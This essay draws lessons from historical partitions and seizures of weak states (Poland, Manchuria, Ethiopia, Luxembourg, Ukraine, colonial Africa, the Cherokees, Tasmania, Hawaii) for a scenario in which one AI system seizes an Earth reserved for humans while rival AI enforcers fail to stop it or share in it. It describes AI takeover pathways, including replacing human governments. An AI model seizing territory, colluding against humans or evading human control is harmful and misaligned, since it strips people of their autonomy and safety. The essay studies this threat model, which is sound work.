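Eighteenth-century Poland was a large, weak country surrounded by Russia, Prussia and Austria. Its first partition grew out of a dispute over Ottoman land. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed at how much territory Russia might keep. Frederick II of Prussia was Russia's ally and didn't want to be dragged into a war between Russia and Austria. He promoted a settlement in which Russia would take less from the Ottomans and all three powers would take land from Poland. In 1772 they took nearly a third of the country.

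Russia got the most land and Austria the most people. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it connected Prussian territories that Poland had separated. The powers could accept unequal shares because they valued different things and none gained enough to frighten the other two.

Maria Theresa, who ruled Austria, thought the partition of Poland was wrong, but she took a share of the territory. She had a direct stake of a sort, but refusing would not have saved Poland. It would only have left Russia and Prussia stronger and Austria with nothing. An AI enforcer that cares about humans could face the same choice if the others were going to seize the reserve anyway.

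Poland then sought protection through a defensive alliance with Prussia, signed in 1790, and adopted a stronger constitution in 1791. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia argued that the new constitution had changed what it had promised to defend, and it sent no help. In 1793 Prussia joined Russia in a second partition. Austria, which was fighting revolutionary France, got nothing. After a Polish uprising in 1794, all three powers divided what was left in 1795, and there was no independent Polish state for the next 123 years.

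France and Britain had some reason to object, but neither could reach Poland without fighting the powers around it. The British politician Edmund Burke raised the problem of precedent, calling Poland a breakfast and asking where the powers would dine. Those powers came close to war with each other over Poland in 1814–15 but settled on a new division. Napoleon took about half of Prussia's territory in 1807, including most of its gains from Poland, though he would hardly have needed Poland as an example.

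Poland's location was a large part of its problem. In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied two centuries of invasions and found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can convincingly promise not to. Douglas Lemke found the same pattern among territories without international recognition. These findings weaken the case that mutual distrust among AI systems would keep Earth neutral.

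One exception was Siam, now Thailand, which lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into its central region. Their agreement is probably the closest precedent for a neutral Earth. Siam kept its independence, but it had already given up land to France and later gave up more to both powers.

### Acquiescence: Manchuria and Ethiopia

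After the First World War, the members of the League of Nations promised to treat a war begun in breach of its rules as an act of war against them all. On paper, this gave every member a stake in the precedent set by every seizure.

In September 1931, Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-run railway in Manchuria, a region of northeastern China, and blamed the Chinese. Japan's army used the incident as an excuse to occupy Manchuria and set up a puppet state, Manchukuo. The League of Nations sent investigators, and in February 1933 it adopted their critical report by 42 votes to one. Japan, which cast the only vote against, left the League and kept Manchuria. The League imposed no sanctions.

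Britain had a navy and large investments in China, but it was in an economic depression and couldn't count on American help. The United States wasn't a League member and did little more than refuse to recognize what Japan had taken. The Soviet Union had a long border with Manchuria and part-owned a railway across it, but it sold its share to Manchukuo in 1935 rather than fight. Owning property inside a seized territory therefore doesn't reliably make the owner fight for it. An AI system that owned half of a mine on Earth might similarly sell its half to the defector.

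The League did more for Ethiopia, which was a member. Italy invaded in October 1935, and within weeks about 50 countries had agreed to restrict trade with it. But the restrictions didn't cover oil, and Britain and France let Italian troopships keep using the Suez Canal. Mussolini reportedly admitted later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions that summer.

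Britain and France held back mainly because they thought they needed Italy as an ally against Germany. In December 1935 their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy control of most of Ethiopia. When the plan leaked, the British public was so angry that the foreign secretary had to resign. Public sympathy for Ethiopia was strong enough to stop a formal partition, but not to get the country restored. The half-hearted sanctions didn't keep Italy friendly either, and it sided with Germany in 1936.

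### The Luxembourg guarantee

A promise to protect a weak state can also fail because of its wording. In 1867 France tried to buy the small duchy of Luxembourg from its ruler, the king of the Netherlands. Prussia, which kept a garrison in the duchy's fortress, objected, and war seemed close. At a conference in London, Prussia agreed to withdraw its garrison if the European powers would guarantee Luxembourg's neutrality. The resulting treaty also required the king to dismantle the fortress, which made Luxembourg less worth seizing.

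Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, had drafted a clause in which the powers promised only to respect Luxembourg's neutrality. Prussia insisted on more, and the final text put that neutrality under the "collective guarantee" of the powers. Stanley told the House of Commons that he had hesitated for two or three days, then accepted because he was certain that a refusal would lead to war. According to Hansard, the record of Britain's parliamentary debates, he called the guarantee a case of "limited liability". He thought the powers might have to act together, but that Britain did not have to make up for the others if they declined.

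Lord Derby, the prime minister and Stanley's father, defended this reading in the House of Lords. He said that a *several* guarantee obliges each party to do its utmost to enforce the agreement, while a *collective* one obliges no party to fight unless they all agree to. His best evidence came from 1856, when seven powers jointly guaranteed the territory of the Ottoman Empire. Fifteen days later, Britain, France and Austria signed a second treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally" and treating any violation as grounds for war. They would not have needed the second treaty if the first had already bound each of them separately.

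Lord Houghton pointed out that the countries most likely to invade Luxembourg, France and Prussia, had both signed the treaty, so a guarantee that applied only when every signatory acted would lapse if either of them invaded. The Duke of Argyll had a more useful interpretation, in which Britain would have to join in if every other signatory except the violator called on it to do so. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard, Earl Russell complained that Prussians were already saying it was no use signing a treaty with England. The Spectator's *The "Collective Guarantee"* had similarly charged in May, a week after the signing, that ministers spoke as if they had never sincerely meant to enforce the guarantee.

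The guarantee was tested 47 years later, when German troops crossed into Luxembourg on the morning of August 2, 1914, and occupied the capital's main railway station. The German chancellor said they had come only to protect the railways from the French, and promised to pay for any damage. The French ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, took a copy of the 1867 treaty to the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Grey replied that Britain had no duty to act because the treaty was collective. According to the historian Gordon Martel, Cambon left in disgust, saying that the British might have to strike the word "honour" from their vocabulary.

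Two days later, Britain went to war over the invasion of Belgium, which the powers had guaranteed separately. The difference in wording may have mattered, but Britain also had far more at stake in Belgium, whose coast is close to England. Several British ministers who were untroubled by the occupation of Luxembourg had said a full invasion of Belgium might change their minds. Separate guarantees hadn't always worked either. When Belgium asked its five guarantors to enforce its treaty rights in 1832, Britain and France sent forces, but Austria, Prussia and Russia refused. So the word "collective" seems to have given Britain an excuse for staying out of Luxembourg, which it would probably have done anyway.

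An agreement to protect Earth could easily repeat the mistake. If all five AI systems have to act together, A can block enforcement because it is one of the five. Leaving A out helps, but a pact under which each enforcer fights only if the others do still gives each of them a veto. Suppose each of the four is willing to fight 80% of the time, independently of the others. They act 41% of the time if all four have to be willing, compared with 97% if any two are enough and the willing ones can find each other.

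Britain had used a better design in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war. It signed a treaty with each country, promising to help it defend Belgium if the other invaded. Neither country did. Each treaty specified who would fight whom, and the treaties didn't depend on the violator's cooperation. But it also helped that France and Prussia were already fighting each other, so invading Belgium would have given the invader a second enemy.

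### How long victims waited

Most of these countries did eventually get their land back.

| Seized | By | Restored | Wait | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq | 1991 | 7 months | A coalition fought to restore it |
| Luxembourg, 1914 | Germany | 1918 | 4 years | Germany lost the First World War |
| Ethiopia, 1936 | Italy | 1941 | 5 years | Italy had gone to war with Britain |
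| Manchuria, 1931 | Japan | 1945 | 14 years | Japan lost the Second World War |
| Poland, 1795 | Russia, Prussia and Austria | 1918 | 123 years | All three empires had collapsed |

Kuwait is the only case in which the enforcers went to war mainly to reverse the seizure. In the other cases, the restoration was a by-product of a larger conflict. Britain did very little for Ethiopia when Italy was a possible ally, and helped to free it once Italy was an enemy. What Britain stood to gain or lose in power had changed, although the injury to Ethiopia was the same.

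Humans might also benefit if A later fought the other systems over something else. But humans would have to survive until then, and the victors would have to choose to give Earth back. The Poles could wait more than a century because the powers that divided Poland wanted people to farm the land, pay taxes and serve in their armies.

### How common seizures have been

Counting ordinary cases helps because famous ones can be misleading. Political scientist Dan Altman has collected data on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's introduction to his 2026 book, *Taking Territory*.

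Conquest of whole countries became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this to a rule against conquest that the United States promoted. The rule protects a state's borders but not its government. *The Return of Conquest* (2022) counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths of those states because they toppled the governments, but notes that the borders did not change. An AI system could likewise respect a rule against owning Earth while replacing every human government with one that took its orders.

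In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) doubts that the rule explains much. He finds that conquest changed its form more than it declined. States used to start wars and then occupy large areas, but today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war. They tend to choose places with few people and no soldiers, because the victim is less likely to fight back. He infers that governments hold back from actions likely to cause wars, rather than from taking land.

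Altman's earlier figures support him. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018) reports that he counted 112 land grabs from 1918 to 2016, 82 of them after the start of 1945. The other 30 took place over 27 years, so the rate was about 1.1 a year in both periods. (The totals include 28 cases in which the victim immediately tried to retake the land.) Over the same century, only 13 public threats persuaded a state to hand over territory. However, The Economist reports that violent bids for land in Altman's data have fallen from about one a year to almost none when small islands and unpopulated areas are excluded.

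Seizures of islands are the most worrying comparison for humans. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, counted 36 of them since 1918. Only one led to a war, when Argentina took the Falklands in 1982 and Britain took them back. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36 cases. Once AI systems have spread through space, Earth would be much like one of these islands, because it would be small, remote, undefended and worth little to anyone who might help.

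The comparison is imperfect because many of the islands had no inhabitants, and outsiders may care more about eight billion people than about an empty reef. As a defense against such seizures, Altman recommends *tripwires*, small forces stationed where an attacker would have to fight them to take the territory, as Western troops were in West Berlin. If B, C, D and E each kept copies of themselves on Earth, A couldn't seize the planet without attacking them too. Altman warns that a tripwire can provoke the other side, and that a victim's allies may think the risk is too high. On Earth, a tripwire would also mean inviting four powerful AI systems to station forces on the human reserve.

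Studies of alliances indicate how often states keep a promise to fight. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that allies did what they had promised in about three-quarters of cases when war came between 1816 and 1944. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found that allies kept their commitments about half the time, with a rate of 66% before 1945 and 22% afterward.

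These rates probably make alliances look worse than they are. An attacker is more likely to pick a victim whose allies seem unreliable, so the rates leave out alliances that deter attacks. That bias does not as easily explain why states honored 74% of their promises to join an attack but only 41% of their promises to defend an ally. A country that joins an attack usually expects to gain something, while a country that defends an ally is mostly trying to avoid a loss that may never reach it. If AI systems behaved similarly, they would be more likely to keep a pact to divide Earth than a pact to protect it.

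### Ukraine

Russia's seizures of Ukrainian territory involved several of these problems. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. They promised no help beyond taking certain kinds of attack to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. As in Luxembourg, one of the guarantors was itself a likely violator.

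Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 almost without a fight. Western governments imposed limited sanctions, and many of their companies kept trading with Russia. When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, the response was much stronger. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut back trade, and gave Ukraine more than $250 billion in weapons and money over the next three years. When the United States stopped approving new aid in 2025, European governments at first made up most of the difference.

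But no government sent its army to fight for Ukraine. The enforcing states had a far larger combined economy than Russia, and many of them said their own security was at stake. But they feared a nuclear war, which Iraq could not have threatened in 1990. At the end of 2025, Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine. Ukraine had kept the rest because Ukrainians did the fighting, with outside help. If humans can't defend Earth themselves, the AI enforcers won't be able to just send weapons and leave the fighting to them.

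The peace talks raised the question of precedent. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to conquer if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other countries recognize it as Russian. Al Majalla's *Are land grabs becoming the norm in today's world* says that Western acceptance would upend the rule against conquest in place since 1945. These are predictions, and Altman's finding that small land grabs continued under that rule counts somewhat against them. Still, recognition may do harm of its own. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* notes that before 1945, treaties signed under threat of force were ordinary and binding. The enforcers could likewise make A's seizure permanent by signing a peace that confirmed it.

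### Peoples outside the legal order

Other states recognized Kuwait, Poland and Ethiopia, but many conquered peoples had no such standing with their conquerors. Accounts of what their history implies for AI directly disagree.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, compared rival AI systems to colonial powers in a comment below *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a discussion of an essay by Robin Hanson. He points out that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves. He imagines a follower of Hanson among the Native Americans who advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power in Europe. He thinks this advice would have been disastrous, and expects rival AI systems to cut humans out of their bargains in the same way.

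#### The division of Africa

Africa is the clearest example. Fourteen governments met in Berlin in 1884–85 and agreed on how to claim land along Africa's coasts. They invited no African ruler. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and then settled the dispute by drawing a line between their territories.

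The balance of power worked well for the European powers but did almost nothing for Africans. No European government needed a particular African kingdom to hold its rivals in check, so when one power seized a kingdom, the others were no less safe. The powers could also compensate any state that felt left behind with land elsewhere, as they had in Poland.

Humanitarian concern helped end King Leopold II of Belgium's rule over the Congo, which he ran as a private possession. His agents used murder and mutilation to force people to collect rubber. After years of campaigning, mainly in Britain and the United States, he gave up the territory to the Belgian state in 1908. Few of the outsiders who intervened because of the cruelty wanted to return the land to the Congolese, who did not gain independence until 1960.

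Imperial powers sometimes refrained from conquest in the nineteenth century, and Goettlich (2025) examines such cases in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*. As the title suggests, a rule against taking territory can be one that thieves agree on for their own convenience. Humans could benefit from a similar rule among AI systems, but only as long as it suited those systems.

#### Cherokee removal

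The Cherokees of the southeastern United States came close to following the advice of Kokotajlo's imaginary prophet. They signed treaties with the federal government, took up modern farming and adopted a written constitution in 1827. When Georgia tried to take control of their land, the dispute reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died.

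Assadi regards this as a blunder. Thomas Jefferson had earlier tried to persuade Native Americans to farm more efficiently, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without much harm. Assadi told Filan that this policy might have required only about a tenth of their land and was working with the Cherokees. He thinks Jackson abandoned it out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had good reason not to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

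Removal was expensive. One war to expel the Seminoles from Florida lasted seven years, cost the government at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers. But the settlers who got the land didn't have to pay for the war, and Georgia's politicians won votes by demanding removal. A seizure can be bad for the strong side as a whole and still profitable for whoever carries it out. The same would be true of A, which would get all of Earth while everyone suffered from the damage to trust.

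Britain had tried harder to hold settlers back before American independence, because a quarrel over Native land could draw in its rivals. Bunk's *How It Became Wrong for Nations to Conquer Others* explains that settler expansion had provoked expensive wars that threatened to unsettle Europe. Some Native nations also gained directly from the rivalry between European powers. The Iroquois could bargain with both Britain and France as long as each wanted them as allies, but they lost much of their leverage when France gave up Canada in 1763.

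Assadi thinks the United States should have policed the settlers, as AI systems might police one another. Filan replied that it would have been hard to police Jackson, since he was the president. If the defector is one of the strongest AI systems, a court ruling in favor of humans may go unenforced, as the Cherokees' ruling did.

#### Tasmania

In Tasmania, the British took all the land. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island when the British arrived in 1803. Settlers wanted their hunting grounds for sheep, and had convicts to do the work. After years of killing on both sides, the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, off the northeast coast. Most of them died there, and 47 were left when the settlement closed in 1847. Aboriginal Tasmanians today are largely descended from Aboriginal women who had lived with seal hunters or settlers.

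No rival power had any interest in helping the Tasmanians. The British government had some concern, and one minister wrote in 1830 that their extinction would leave a permanent stain on Britain's reputation. But the government was in London, months away by ship, and did little to prevent it.

Assadi accepts that this was close to a total expropriation, perhaps the only one that was clearly rational for the conquerors. He argues that the technological gap was enormous, that the two sides had never shared a legal system, and that the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with. The last point is doubtful, because the Tasmanians could talk to the British and reach an understanding with them, although this did not save them. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent years persuading the remaining groups to surrender. In 1846, some survivors petitioned Queen Victoria,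 saying that they had not been prisoners but had freely given up their country under an agreement with the governor.

### Whether total expropriation was rare

Assadi's broader reply to Kokotajlo is that conquerors seldom took everything. The Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family into nobles and let the allied city of Tlaxcala keep some of its land. Some Indian princes kept their estates throughout British rule, and the royal house of Hyderabad lost its position only in 1948, after the British had left. According to one old story, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would be more profitable.

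This corrects the idea that conquest usually means extermination. Filan objected that conquerors such as the Romans have often enslaved people even when they didn't take all the land. Assadi thought even Rome didn't usually enslave most of a conquered population. Assadi is probably right, but the survival of a royal family is little evidence of how everyone else fared. Most of the native population of Mexico died in the century after the conquest, largely from new diseases, while a few Aztec nobles held their titles.

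The examples are also awkward for Assadi's case because in each one, the treatment of the weaker people depended on whether the stronger side had a use for them. The Mongols spared the Chinese because living peasants pay taxes. The Spanish and British kept local rulers because those rulers made it easier to govern a large population that did useful work. In Tasmania and Georgia, the newcomers wanted the land and had little use for the people on it.

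| People | Standing in the strong side's law | Why the strong side wanted them there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwaitis | Full | They sold oil | Got their country back |
| Poles | Full | Taxes, farm work and soldiers | Lost their state but stayed on the land |
| Indian princes | Partial | They helped to govern | Lost their independence but kept much of their property |
| Cherokees | Partial, with treaties and a court ruling | Little reason | Removed, with many deaths |
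| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Very little | Little reason | Lost their land, and nearly all died |

In these cases, being useful seems to have protected people better than having legal rights. Five cases can't prove a rule, and someone else might choose a different five. But in the future Assadi describes, humans live on what they own and do no useful work, which would put them in the lower half of the table.

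### Which of these groups humans would resemble

Unlike the Cherokees, humans would not be outsiders who had to ask for recognition, because AI systems would develop under human law. This is a large advantage, and Assadi's hopes for gradual integration depend on it.

In response, Kokotajlo imagines an Atlantis that Europeans discover in 1500. Its coast is impossible to attack, so they can come only as traders, servants and craftsmen, on terms the Atlanteans choose. But the Atlanteans forbid themselves to learn European ideas, just as humans may be unable to keep up with AI. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would lose control long before then, even if the Europeans had arrived gradually and legally.

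Hawaii's history was similar to that of the fictional Atlantis. In 1843 Britain and France promised never to take possession of Hawaii, then an independent kingdom. American settlers advised the king and helped write the kingdom's property laws, and their families came to own many of its sugar plantations. In 1893 a group made up mostly of American and European residents overthrew the queen, with American marines standing by. The United States annexed Hawaii five years later and took over about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land without paying for it. Britain and France kept their promises but did nothing to stop the United States.

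Hawaii partly supports each side. Sharing a legal system didn't protect the Hawaiian state or its public land, but the new rulers generally respected private land titles, including those of Hawaiians. For humans, a similar outcome would mean losing the reserve and control of Earth, while many people kept their houses and savings. That would still be much better than what happened in Tasmania.

The most likely comparison also depends on when the seizure happens. If A struck early, while Earth held most of the world's industry, humans would be in something like Poland's position, on valuable land that rivals on either side could gain by dividing. They might still be useful enough for the AI systems to keep them there. If A struck much later, humans would be more like the Cherokees, with good legal documents but nothing their neighbors needed. They would be like the Kuwaitis only if some powerful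 system depended on something that humans could provide and A would withhold.

Even a restoration might not last. Kokotajlo considers a case in which all but one of the AI systems join with humans to defeat the remaining one, and asks whom the winners would turn on next. As AI systems grow stronger, humans contribute less to any coalition, and an AI that had to protect them in a war would be at a disadvantage. Prussia went from being Poland's ally to partitioning it in three years, so this risk is hard to dismiss.

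Lemke's data on territories since 1810 include places that govern themselves without international recognition, such as Somaliland. According to a review by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, the respect for sovereignty that took hold after 1945 seems to have lowered the rate at which these territories ceased to exist even more than the rate for recognized states. A rule that strong states adopted for one another can therefore also protect outsiders.
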